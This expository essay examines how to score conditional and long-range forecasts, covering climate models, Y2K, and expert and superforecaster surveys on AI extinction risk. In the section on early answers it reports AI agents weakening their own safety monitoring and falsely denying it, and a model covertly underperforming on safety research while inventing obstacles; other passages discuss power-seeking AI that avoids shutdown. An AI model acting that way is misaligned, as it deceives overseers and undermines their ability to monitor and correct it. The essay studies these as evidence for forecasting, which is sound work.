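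Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds a forcing of about 3.7 watts per square metre, so dividing warming by forcing and multiplying by 3.7 gives the warming to expect as carbon dioxide doubles. Suppose a model projected 0.6°C of warming from 1.5 watts of extra forcing, and the world then warmed by 0.45°C from 1.1 watts. The projection was a third too warm. But the model's figures imply 1.48°C of warming per doubling and the observed figures imply 1.51°C, so almost all of the error came from the forcing.

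A projection passed if uncertainty could explain its difference from the observations, at the usual 95% level. Ten of the 17 projections passed when judged on warming over time, and 14 passed when judged on warming relative to forcing.

The most famous of the projections that changed from fail to pass came from a 1988 paper by James Hansen of NASA, which featured in testimony to Congress that year. The scenario that Hansen's team called the most plausible overestimated later warming by about 54%, but its forcing also grew 27% faster than the real forcing. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves about 21% too much warming for a given amount of forcing, which is within the uncertainty. In *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?*, Gavin Schmidt (2019) presented the study evaluating these projections, which he co-wrote, as a success for the models. In a comment below the article,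 the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. took it as confirmation that Hansen's forecasts "ran hot". I think both are right, because anyone who planned for the scenario's temperatures planned for too much warming, but the model still gave a good estimate of the effect of a given amount of carbon dioxide.

The adjustment can also reduce a forecaster's credit. A 1970 projection by J. Murray Mitchell was among the most accurate on temperature, with a skill score of 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming no change. Mitchell assumed too little forcing and a climate too sensitive to it, and the errors cancelled out. Judged on warming relative to forcing, his projection scores 0.41 and fails. A 1971 projection by Rasool and Schneider fails both tests because their model left out some of the physics. Schneider later redid the calculation with a colleague, and the new version was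 far more accurate.

The rise from 10 to 14 overstates how much the adjustment improved the results. The average skill score was 0.69 on both tests, so the adjustment raised some projections' scores and lowered others. Uncertainty about past forcing also makes it harder for a projection to fail the second test. The 17 projections are not independent either, since three came from Hansen's 1988 paper.

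The method breaks down for Hansen's Scenario C, in which emissions fall so sharply that forcing stays roughly constant after 2000. Because the oceans respond slowly, the planet keeps warming for a while after forcing stops rising, and the ratio of warming to forcing is no longer very meaningful. Scenario C fails the adjusted test although it uses the same model as the two scenarios that pass. The adjustment works only if the real inputs changed in roughly the way the forecaster assumed.

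### Whether AI forecasts can be adjusted in the same way

Hausfather and colleagues could make the adjustment because the old papers listed their assumed inputs, and because scientists can estimate forcing without using the temperatures they want to explain and agree on roughly how temperature responds to it.

The closest equivalent for AI is computing power, which outsiders can estimate from chip sales and data centres, so a crude version of the test is possible. In 2025 computing power mostly grew as fast as *AI 2027* forecast, but progress on several benchmarks was slower, so a shortage of chips cannot explain those misses.

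However, AI has no agreed equivalent of the physics. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* ranks questions by how predictable they are. At the top are questions where science supplies a mechanism that most people accept, and at the bottom are questions about emerging technologies, where experts disagree about the causal mechanisms as well as the probabilities. More computing power reliably makes a language model better at predicting text, but no accepted formula gives the amount needed to replace a programmer, let alone to endanger humanity.

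Better algorithms are another important input, but they are difficult to measure separately. Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress from how much models have improved at a given level of computing power. Using that estimate to excuse a forecast of how good models would become is close to circular.

A forecaster can still make the adjustment possible by stating in advance which inputs the outcome depends on, and how, as in "When a training run uses 100 times as much computing power as today's largest, AI will be able to do this job." If training runs reach that level five years later than expected, the forecast can still earn credit for the relation it stated. The same applies to a sceptic who wrote that AI would not do the job before 2050 and stated that this assumed flat spending on chips. If AI does the job sooner, the sceptic was wrong about the date but may have been right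 about how much computing power the job needed.

### Warnings that prevent what they warn of

A warning is often a forecast that disaster will strike unless people act, with the "unless" part left unstated. If people act and no disaster follows, either the warning worked or there was never much danger.

The year-2000 computer problem, or Y2K, is the classic case. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so computers might read "00" as 1900. Some people predicted failures of electricity, transport and banking on 1 January 2000. The United States spent about $100 billion to prevent them, and estimates of worldwide spending run as high as $500 billion. Hundreds of faults appeared in the new year, including delayed Medicare payments and trouble with a spy satellite, but none caused serious disruption.

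*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, concluded that the spending on Y2K preparations had been necessary. Quiggin's *The Y2K scare* (2005) concluded that most of it had been wasted. Neither the committee nor Quiggin was neutral, since the committee had spent almost two years urging people to prepare, and Quiggin, an Australian economist, had publicly called the problem exaggerated in 1999.

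The quiet New Year in America can hardly settle whether the threat was serious. A quiet night in countries that did little to repair their computers is much more informative. Suppose that a serious threat would leave a 90% chance of a quiet night in a country that had made thorough repairs, but only a 30% chance in one that had done little. If the threat was trivial, the chance is 99% in both. A quiet night then favours the sceptics by only 1.1 to 1 (0.99 / 0.90) in the first country, but by 3.3 to 1 (0.99 / 0.30) in the second.

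Several places did little to prepare for Y2K. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only a fifth of Italians thought the problem serious. Many small businesses and schools also did little, and Quiggin points out that they had few problems, if any. Defenders of the repairs explain this in several ways. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argues that developing countries, Russia and eastern Europe depended less on technology and were more used to coping when it failed. The Senate committee, which found the calm abroad "somewhat surprising", suggests that latecomers did more in the last two months of 1999 than anyone realised and learned from the countries that had started earlier.

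Quiggin replies that Italy had many computers, and that countries with older machines should have suffered more. If countries that started late could copy the repairs of those that started early so cheaply, Australia could have waited and done the same. I find this argument persuasive for Italy but less so for poor countries.

A better objection is that some countries may have hidden their failures. According to the committee, 32 countries reported no incidents to the official international centre, although reliable news services had reported faults in many of them. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* reports that Senator Robert Bennett, the committee's chairman, said people overseas had been too embarrassed to talk about their problems. Countries could have hidden faults such as a broken payroll system, but they could hardly have hidden a national power cut.

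Early tests also provide evidence. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so some of their software had to handle the new date months ahead. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of Y2K failures would occur in 1999, which implied about twice as many afterwards. Quiggin argues that since nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, the best estimate for 2000 was also zero. Repairs may partly explain the lack of critical failures, but organisations that had prepared poorly reported none either.

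The most direct evidence comes from examining equipment before it was repaired. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2–3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and other equipment, would fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests put the figure at 0.001%, at least two thousand times lower. Repairs cannot explain the difference, because the tests measured how many chips had the fault. But programmers in large organisations did fix many real bugs, as Quiggin later acknowledged in *Y2K*.

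The warning that old business software would mishandle dates was largely true, and people heeded it, but the warning that chips everywhere would fail and bring down the infrastructure was false. A forecaster who issued both deserves credit only for the first. Whether governments were right to spend the money is a separate question, which depends on what they could have known in 1998, before they had the chip tests.

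### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

If AI development is deliberately slowed, forecasters who predicted rapid progress or a catastrophe provided there was no "substantial" slowdown can say that their condition failed. Scoring them fairly requires a definition of "substantial" written beforehand. Otherwise the forecasters could later count a few weeks' delay at one company, and their critics could refuse to count anything short of a worldwide ban.

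It also requires a probability for the slowdown, as with A above. If the slowdown happens, a forecaster who gave it 5% scores ln 0.05 = −3.00 for that part, and one who gave it 40% scores −0.92. People who warn about AI in the hope of causing a slowdown should be especially willing to give this probability, since it reflects how far they expect others to listen.

The problem with mask mandates also applies here, because governments are more likely to slow AI down if it is advancing alarmingly fast. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and that without a slowdown the chance of some powerful AI by 2030 is 80% if progress is fast and 20% if it is slow. If slowdowns happen in 60% of the fast cases and 10% of the slow ones, the chance of that AI given that no slowdown happens is 38%. If someone could prevent any slowdown, the chance would be 50%. Two forecasters who agree on all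 these assumptions could therefore give different numbers because they interpret "no slowdown" differently.

After a slowdown, much of the same kind of evidence that helped judge Y2K forecasts would help again. Companies or countries that did not take part would show what AI did without a slowdown, just as Italy showed what happened to unrepaired computers. Forecasts for the period before the slowdown would still count in full. Tests could show how often models had the dangerous faults people had worried about, before anyone fixed them. The length of the slowdown also matters, because a six-month pause might excuse a forecast that was a year early but not one that was fifteen years early.

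For the gravest warnings, some of this evidence may be missing. A country that ignored Y2K risked mainly its own computers, so other countries could compare its results with their own. But if one careless developer could cause a catastrophe for everyone, any group that ignored the warning would put everyone else at risk, even if it provided a useful comparison. Judges would then have to rely mostly on tests of the faults themselves and on whether the forecasters had been right about the smaller events they expected first.

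## Near-term questions as evidence about distant ones

Forecasts of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100 can't be scored for decades, and if extinction happens, almost nobody will be left to score them. Forecasters therefore look for earlier events that should happen if the danger is real. A question about such an event is called an indicator question, and the distant question is called the target question.

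The answer to an indicator question can change what each forecaster believes about the target and how much weight an onlooker gives to each forecaster. Suppose Emma and Finn forecast both questions and say how likely the target would be if the indicator occurred.

| | Target | Indicator | Target, if the indicator occurs | Target, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emma | 10% | 30% | 20% | 5.7% |
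| Finn | 1% | 10% | 2% | 0.9% |

We can calculate the last column from the others, because Emma's 10% has to be the average of 20% and the missing figure, with weights of 30% and 70%.

Someone who trusts Emma and Finn equally starts with a blended forecast of 5.5%. If the indicator occurs, both forecasters double their estimates, which would raise the blend to 11% if the weights stayed equal. But Emma gave the indicator three times the probability that Finn did, so the weights shift to 75% for Emma and 25% for Finn, and the blend rises to 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 2% = 15.5%. If the indicator does not occur, the weights shift to 44% for Emma and 56% for Finn, and the blend falls to 3%.

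The onlooker has learned a lot, but Emma and Finn are no closer to agreeing. Emma's estimate was ten times Finn's beforehand and remains so if the indicator occurs.

Some near-term questions bear on the distant question or distinguish between the forecasters, but not both. If Emma and Finn had both given the indicator a 30% chance, its occurrence would favour neither of them, however much it alarmed them. If they disagreed about next year's chip sales, the result would favour one of them even if both thought chip sales had nothing to do with extinction. In that case, it is doubtful that the more accurate forecaster should gain any weight on the target question.

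### Value of information

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock also works, wanted to find the questions that would change people's minds the most. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), they measure a question's value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects its answer to change their forecast on the target question. With C for the indicator and U for the target, the formula is

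VOI = P(C) × D(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U given not C), P(U))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability p is from an old one q:

D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The value of information is how much the forecaster expects learning whether the indicator occurs to improve their log score on the target question. For Emma, D is 0.0444 if the indicator occurs and 0.0119 if it does not, so the value is 0.3 × 0.0444 + 0.7 × 0.0119 = 0.022.

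That number is hard to interpret without a maximum to compare it with. The most informative thing Emma could learn is the answer to the target question itself, which would be worth −(0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.9 ln 0.9) = 0.325. The indicator therefore has 6.7% of the maximum value for Emma. It has only 0.8% for Finn, although both would double their estimates if it occurred. The values differ because 60% of Emma's risk is in futures where the indicator occurs (30% × 20%, or six of her ten percentage points), compared with 20% of Finn's.

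A question with a low percentage of the maximum value can still change someone's mind a lot. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe someone who gives an AI catastrophe a 25% chance. The answer to some question has a 20% chance of lowering this estimate to 6.2%, and otherwise would raise it to 29.7%. That question has only about 5% of the maximum value, even though one of its answers would reduce the person's estimate by three quarters.

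### Building the questions

The conditional-trees study ran from May 2022 to October 2023. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Interviewees first answered the target question by estimating the probability that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100. They then suggested events that might happen by dates such as 2030, 2050 and 2070, looking for those that would raise their estimate the most. They had to consider each event at least 10% likely. A conditional tree is a diagram of their answers in which each event is a fork and each branch ends in a new probability of extinction.

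The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters spent about a minute judging each one. The eleven that passed this screening went into a longer survey, along with two popular questions from Metaculus. There the superforecasters had about 20 minutes for each question. They later rated eight more popular questions from forecasting sites and two that the screening had eliminated. Eleven experts who worried much more about AI also rated a few questions each. The experts put the chance of extinction at 17% on average, and the superforecasters put it at 0.25%.

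The table gives each group's average probability for some of the events, followed by the question's value as a percentage of the maximum.

| Event | By | Superforecasters: probability, value | Experts: probability, value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 6%, 6.34% | not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of voting, travel, their savings or the like | 2030 | 16%, 3.55% | 37%, 1.26% |
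| Developers shut down an AI that seeks power | 2050 | 38%, 1.59% | 54%, 3.00% |
| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible and cheap | 2030 | 39%, 1.37% | 25%, 0.18% |
| An AI from a top company behaves deceptively | 2030 | 32%, 0.98% | 66%, 0.85% |
| AI buys goods and services on its own | 2030 | 35%, 0.02% | 54%, 0.98% |
| No AI is both highly capable and demonstrably aligned | 2070 | 34%, 0.37% | 46%, 14.71% |

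"Aligned" here means that the AI reliably has the goals its developers intended.

The interview questions that resolve by 2030 were nine times as informative as popular questions with similar dates from forecasting sites, based on the superforecasters' ratings (p = .025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could easily be chance (p = .10). The comparison favours the interview questions because people on forecasting sites choose questions that interest them, and nobody had selected the popular ones as clues to extinction. One popular question was whether AI would be able to generate a full-length film by 2028. Even the interview questions for 2030 were only slightly informative, averaging 1.2% of the maximum.

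The best question reached only 6.34% of the maximum value among the superforecasters, and only because of one person's answers. One person's answers also explain the score of the best question for 2030, which was about AI shutting people out of ordinary life. That superforecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Half of the extinction risk they estimated therefore came from cases where the event happened. The question had 25% of the maximum value for them, and an average of about 0.5% for the other seven. McCaslin and colleagues kept such answers in the average because, in a group of eight, one unusual opinion may represent a real faction.

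The ratings were also unstable. For the 2030 questions, the superforecasters' one-minute ratings had a correlation of only 0.03 with the 20-minute ratings they gave two months later. All of them rated a question about revenue from deep learning as worthless in the quick round, but it ranked second in the slow one. The extra time to think may explain part of this, and some questions had been reworded, but such an unstable ranking is a poor guide to which events to watch. The ratings for later dates were more stable, mainly because the same question scored far above the rest both times.

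Questions about single events also don't show how a combination of events would change a forecast, so the superforecasters went through all sixteen combinations of four events: the million deaths, the exclusion from ordinary life, the power-seeking AI and the pathogens. If none of the four happened, their average estimate would fall to 0.3 times its starting level. If all four happened, it would rise 10.7-fold, from 0.94% to about 10%, which is still lower than the experts' starting estimate.

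Their average at the start of that survey was 0.94%, up from 0.25% about eight months earlier. This rise came before any of the indicators resolved. Two superforecasters had changed their minds in the meantime, one of them from 1% to 4.2%.

### Early answers

Most of the questions have years to run, but a few may already have an answer. The question about deceptive AI resolves "yes" if at least one of these things happens by 2030:

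- an AI from one of the top three companies does something its designers did not intend, and an official or internal inquiry reports that it acted, or may have acted, deceptively towards its developers or users;
- such an AI causes at least $10,000 of damage, and a panel of experts concludes that it was hiding its plans from people or deceiving them about those plans;
- a top company publicly reports that one of its most advanced systems behaved deceptively, intentionally misrepresented its goals, or did something equivalent.

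Two OpenAI reports very probably satisfy the last test. In October 2026, the company described agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. In November, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* reported that the company's GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that staff had seen it invent obstacles. A strict referee might be unsure whether either system meant to deceive, since OpenAI said the October behaviour could be "benign".

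A "yes" would favour the experts by about 2 to 1 (66% against 32%). It should also make the superforecasters more worried, since on average they expected a "yes" to multiply their estimates by 3.2, while the experts expected hardly any change. But only five experts rated the question, and the last test is much easier to meet than the other two. A forecaster who had the $10,000 accident in mind could have been right about that and still given too low a probability.

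One of the tests for the question about AI that buys things is whether products designed to make complex purchasing decisions on their own have at least a million users. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can make purchases through a user's accounts. More than 10 million people had set up accounts with Muse, Meta's competing agent, by October 2026, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*. If general-purpose agents like these count, the answer is probably "yes" already or soon will be.

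The superforecasters expected to learn almost nothing about the risk of extinction from people letting AI do their shopping. The four experts who rated the question expected to multiply their estimates of that risk by 1.6 on average. Anyone could now ask them whether their estimates have risen that much. McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying the participants again as questions resolve from 2030 onwards, but a question that resolves early allows a first check sooner.

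The question about power-seeking AI sets two conditions. The first is that a system does something such as hacking or taking steps to get round its developers' attempts to curtail it, and the agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring appear to meet this condition. The second is that the developers try to disable or destroy the system because of that behaviour, and ending one task would hardly count.

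Exclusion from ordinary life would be much harder to miss. It would count if, for example, AI kept at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election in a liberal democracy. For comparison, American laws that bar people with felony convictions from voting affect about 2.5%. In December 2025, Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* stood at 34%, but only about five people had traded on it.

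Informative questions don't seem to be popular. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets anyone try the target question, the top indicators and the conditional forecasts. Two months after it opened, the question about shutting down a power-seeking AI had 12 forecasters, who gave it 70%. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* had about two traders in May 2026, too few for its prices to mean much.

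### The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute ran one in April and May 2023, after experts and superforecasters in an earlier tournament had disagreed widely about AI and hardly persuaded each other. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two of them experts. The eleven concerned participants were all experts, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The participants were chosen because they disagreed, so they don't represent experts or superforecasters in general.

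Over eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and by video, and looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds about the risk that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants. Much of that movement had other causes. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to political and public attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

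Misunderstanding does not seem to explain why the two groups stayed so far apart, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. Small movements are also common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of surveyed scholars who had taken part in one described a change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

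To find questions that might bring the groups together, the researchers used the value of discrimination, which is how much two people's disagreement should shrink, on average, once they know the answer. It can be negative, because some answers push people further apart. The full formula measures disagreement with Kullback–Leibler divergence, but this example uses percentage points for simplicity. Emma and Finn are 9 points apart. If their indicator occurs, the gap will double to 18 points, and if it does not, the gap will shrink to 4.8. They also disagree about how likely the indicator is, so the formula uses a compromise between their probabilities, in this case 18%. The expected gap is 0.18 × 18 + 0.82 × 4.8 = 7.2 points, so the question should reduce their disagreement by a fifth on average.

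The best question that Rosenberg and colleagues found for 2030 was whether METR, which measures how long a task AI can handle, or a similar group would find an AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer should narrow the gap for the median pair of a sceptic and a concerned participant by much less, from 22.7 points to 21.48 on average, or about 5%.

Percentage points make this look slightly worse than it is. A sceptic who went from 0.12% to 1.2% would have raised their estimate tenfold but moved only about one point closer to someone at 20%. Even so, an onlooker would learn little from the two groups' revisions about whether the risk is nearer 1% or 20%.

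The METR question is informative to both sides for different reasons. Sceptics tended to distrust theoretical arguments about AI risk, but they would take a demonstration of dangerous abilities seriously. Concerned participants already found those arguments convincing, and they would be surprised and reassured if AI progressed for years without such abilities appearing.

Most of the other top questions appealed to only one group. The sceptics favoured questions about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking, while the concerned group favoured questions about alignment and research on it. This fits where each group saw the main uncertainty. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and doubted that even an advanced AI could easily kill everyone, so they wanted evidence that it could do serious harm. The concerned group thought humanity would probably fare badly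 once AI was much more capable than people, as many large mammals did after humans arrived, so much depended on whether researchers could make such an AI safe.

Much of the disagreement is also about what happens after 2030, which questions resolving by then cannot test. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI, including a halving of the population, and the concerned group gave 40%. Two people with these views could agree about everything that happens before 2030 and still disagree widely about 2100.

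The Forecasting Research Institute adds that probably no single question would greatly reduce disagreement this large, because if one existed, the disagreement would already be smaller. It invites readers to propose better questions. One question that was highly informative in both groups was whether a participant's own peers would change their minds by 2030. Relying on peers may be sensible, since trusted colleagues who change their minds have probably learned something, but the question doesn't specify what to look for in the world.

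### The untested link

When an indicator resolves, it tests what forecasters said about the indicator, but not what they said about its connection to the target. Suppose a third forecaster, Gita, agrees with Emma that the indicator has a 30% chance, but gives the target only a 2% chance if the indicator occurs and 1% overall. If the indicator occurs, Gita earns as much credit as Emma. An onlooker who had trusted Emma, Finn and Gita equally would raise their estimate of the target from 4% to 9.7%, compared with the 15.5% they would reach without Gita. How alarmed the onlooker should be therefore depends on whether the comparison included anyone like Gita, and the indicator provides no evidence about whether she or Emma is right about the link.

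McCaslin and colleagues concede that nobody knows how accurate people are at conditional forecasts of this kind. Their superforecasters often started with probabilities that contradicted each other. For example, someone who puts the overall chance of extinction at 1% cannot also give an event a 50% chance of happening and extinction a 4% chance if it does, because those two numbers imply an overall chance of at least 2%.

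It can be unclear whether a near-term event should raise or lower a forecast of distant risk. In the tree study, the experts expected to be 1.9 times as worried if AI shut many people out of ordinary life. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that such a "warning shot" might frighten governments into acting and so reduce the risk. The researchers replied that many of the same experts had considered a different warning in the adversarial collaboration, in which AI killed many people or did great damage. The concerned group said that event would make it less worried, mostly for the reason the reader gave. The sample was tiny and the two events differ, so the answers may not conflict. But if a disaster can be evidence of lower future risk, a referee needs to know in advance which forecaster would interpret it that way and why.

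### Indicators as targets

Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people try to meet it. Suppose 90% of safe AI systems and 30% of dangerous ones pass a safety test. A pass then favours "safe" by 3 to 1. If developers train their systems to pass, and 80% of the dangerous ones now do, a pass favours "safe" by only 1.1 to 1. Forecasters who predicted the pass would still be right about the indicator, but the indicator would no longer be strong evidence about the target.

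The experts' most informative question is vulnerable to this problem. It asks whether, by 2070, any AI has high scores on tests of knowledge and programming, does well on the best alignment tests, and has convinced leading safety researchers that it is truly aligned. Developers can train an AI to do well on the tests. The researchers' opinion is a useful safeguard because the question asks them specifically about systems that only appear aligned, but they would base that opinion partly on the same kind of tests.

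Other questions depend on what companies choose to do. The deception question can resolve "yes" because a company publishes an embarrassing finding, so a company that looked less carefully or published less would seem safer. The power-seeking question requires developers to try to disable the system. If they saw the same behaviour and left the system running, the question could resolve "no" even though the situation was more dangerous. Questions that rely on outside testers such as METR avoid some of this problem if companies give the testers access to their best models.

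### Answers that come too late

The value of information does not depend on when the answer arrives. In the tree study, the experts' ratings averaged 5.9% of the maximum for questions about 2050 and 2070, but 0.63% for those about 2030 (p = .043). Their highest-rated question, at 14.71%, resolves in 2070. Many of the same people took part in the adversarial collaboration, where the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force in the world was 2045. If that date is right, the 2070 question will resolve 25 years too late to help.

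The superforecasters' best question has a similar drawback. Its warning would come only after AI had killed a million people, and a panel could then take up to two more years to judge the world's response. The reader who asked about warning shots also pointed out that the most dangerous systems might give no warning, because they would probably be good at hiding what they could do.

Questions about what is possible can be answered before anyone is harmed. METR can test whether an AI can copy itself before one does so in the world, and a panel can judge whether extinction-level pathogens are feasible before anyone makes one. The superforecasters agreed more about the value of the pathogen question than about that of any other question for 2030. But a catastrophe that is possible may still not happen, and none of them rated the question's value above 5.2% of the maximum.

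## Scoring forecasters against each other's forecasts

Forecasters must wait years for a score even on an indicator question that resolves in 2030. Reciprocal scoring removes the wait by comparing their forecasts with other people's forecasts instead of with events. Karger and colleagues proposed it in 2021 to score questions that take decades to resolve and questions that never resolve, such as how many lives a policy would have saved.

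The organisers recruit forecasters with strong records and randomly divide them into two panels that cannot communicate with each other. Each forecaster predicts the other panel's median forecast. The organisers then calculate each panel's median, and each person's reward falls with the squared distance between their forecast and the other panel's median. If that median is 10%, someone who said 12% has a penalty of 0.02² = 0.0004, and someone who said 30% has a penalty of 0.2² = 0.04.

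The idea is that forecasters who know the other panel is skilled and trying to be accurate can best predict its answer by working out the right answer themselves.

### Why honest effort can be the best strategy

In game theory, a set of choices is an equilibrium if nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. Suppose Hana, Ivan and Jo each forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. It is an equilibrium for all three to say 500 million, but also for all three to say 0, because anyone who changed their answer alone would lose the prize.

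Karger and colleagues add assumptions that rule out the lazy equilibria. Hana always does the modelling, and the others know that at least one person does. The prize is worth the work, and everyone expects that people who do the work will reach the same answer. Ivan and Jo can then win only by saying 500 million, and they have to do the modelling to find that number.

The proof depends on the all-or-nothing prize. For real tournaments, Karger and colleagues recommend a version in which people predict a median, which one conscientious person hardly affects. If eleven members of a twelve-person panel say 0 and Hana says 500 million, the median is still 0, and the other panel does best by saying 0 too. So a lazy equilibrium can persist unless forecasters expect about half of each panel to do the work.

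A second model in the paper covers forecasters who also care about the truth. Each one chooses how much effort e to make and receives a piece of evidence about the true value θ. The evidence is right on average, and the variance of its error is 1/e. A forecaster who reports f then gets

U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

Here f̄ is the average of everyone's forecasts, C(e) is the cost of effort e, α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth, and π is the size of the prize for agreement. The best report is an average of the forecaster's estimate of the truth, weighted by α, and their estimate of what others will say, weighted by π. In this model, a forecaster's own evidence is their best guide to both, so the two estimates are the same and the forecaster reports what they believe.

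Forecasters also put in more effort when the prize is bigger. If each unit of effort costs the same, the best level of effort is proportional to the square root of α + π. Quadrupling that sum doubles the effort and halves the variance of the error.

The weak point is that nobody in this model can believe one thing and expect the others to say something else.

### A test on questions with answers

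In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tried the method on ten questions that would resolve on the last day of the month, including the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney, new Covid cases in India and the number of earthquakes worldwide. They recruited 1,479 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They excluded 195 for reasons such as failing attention checks or finishing too fast, which left 1,284.

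The researchers randomly assigned these people to three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes on Brier scores, and another competed for the same prizes on how closely their forecasts matched those of a panel of 17 superforecasters. The control group entered a lottery in which accuracy made no difference. For each question, participants gave five percentiles of their probability distribution, from the 5th to the 95th, including the median. The superforecasters answered the same questions and competed on Brier scores.

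| Group | People | Error, median forecasts | Error, full distributions | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

Each figure is for the median person in the group. Errors are in standard deviations from the control group's mean, and lower is better. On the median forecasts, the difference between reciprocal and Brier scoring could easily be chance (p = .40), and both groups clearly beat the control group. On the full distributions, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring (p = .03) but still better than no scoring.

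This is good evidence that people work harder and forecast better when they expect to be compared with experts, but weaker evidence for having two panels predict each other. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that the participants were predicting a superior panel rather than their equals, which gave them a stronger reason to be honest. The instructions also told them that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible.

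The participants also had little idea what the superforecasters would say. For new Covid cases in India, the superforecasters' median was about 75,000. The group trying to match them gave about 122,000, close to the Brier group's 118,000. People who can't guess the panel's answer have little choice but to make their own forecast. In the debate about AI risk, by contrast, published surveys show what superforecasters and experts think, so anyone could copy the panel's likely answer instead of forecasting.

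### Ranking Covid policies

The second study used the method on questions that nobody can resolve. In summer 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters spent two weeks forecasting American deaths from Covid. They forecast deaths as things stood, and then under each of eleven policies and two combinations of policies, assuming that the government introduced them immediately. Each person's bonus depended on how closely they matched the other team's medians. These are some of the results for 2020:

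| Policy | Median forecast of lives saved |
|---|---|
| Mask mandate, free masks and stay-at-home order together | 48,000 |
| Three-week stay-at-home order | 27,500 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 10 people | 22,250 |
| Federal mask mandate | 20,750 |
| Closing schools | 15,000 |
| Federal contact tracing programme | 8,500 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 50 people | 7,500 |
| $20 billion prize for a vaccine | 0 |

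The forecasters expected the effects of the combined policies to overlap, since the separate figures for the three parts add up to 64,750. The two teams ranked the policies in much the same order (rank correlation 0.83). This shows that the forecasts were stable but not that they were accurate, because both teams could read the same epidemiological models and the organisers were paying them to agree.

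Karger and colleagues therefore compared the ranking with later research. A study of 114 European regions also found that limits on large gatherings were among the least effective measures and that strict mask rules probably did more than closing schools and universities. Other studies found little evidence that contact tracing saved lives. But several found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. Karger and colleagues suggest this may be because the order they described was stricter than most real ones.

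*Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, separately compared the forecasters' order with a well-known paper on Covid measures and found it roughly right. It added that this was not very impressive, because the forecasters could have found the same paper and repeated its results.

The forecasts of deaths as things stood did resolve, and they were too low for both years. The median forecast for American Covid deaths in 2020 was 280,000. Almost 379,000 people died, which was within the range the forecasters had considered possible. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The typical forecaster had given a 5% chance of more than 300,000 deaths in the whole year. Two panels can therefore agree closely on which policies are best even when their combined forecasts of the death toll are far too low.

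### The cost of disagreeing

Nineteen of the forecasters answered an anonymous survey afterwards. Twelve said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. Seven people said one reason was that their own team's median was a good guide to the other team's, "even if it was objectively inaccurate". Four had suspected the other team of bias, and three thought they had information the other team lacked.

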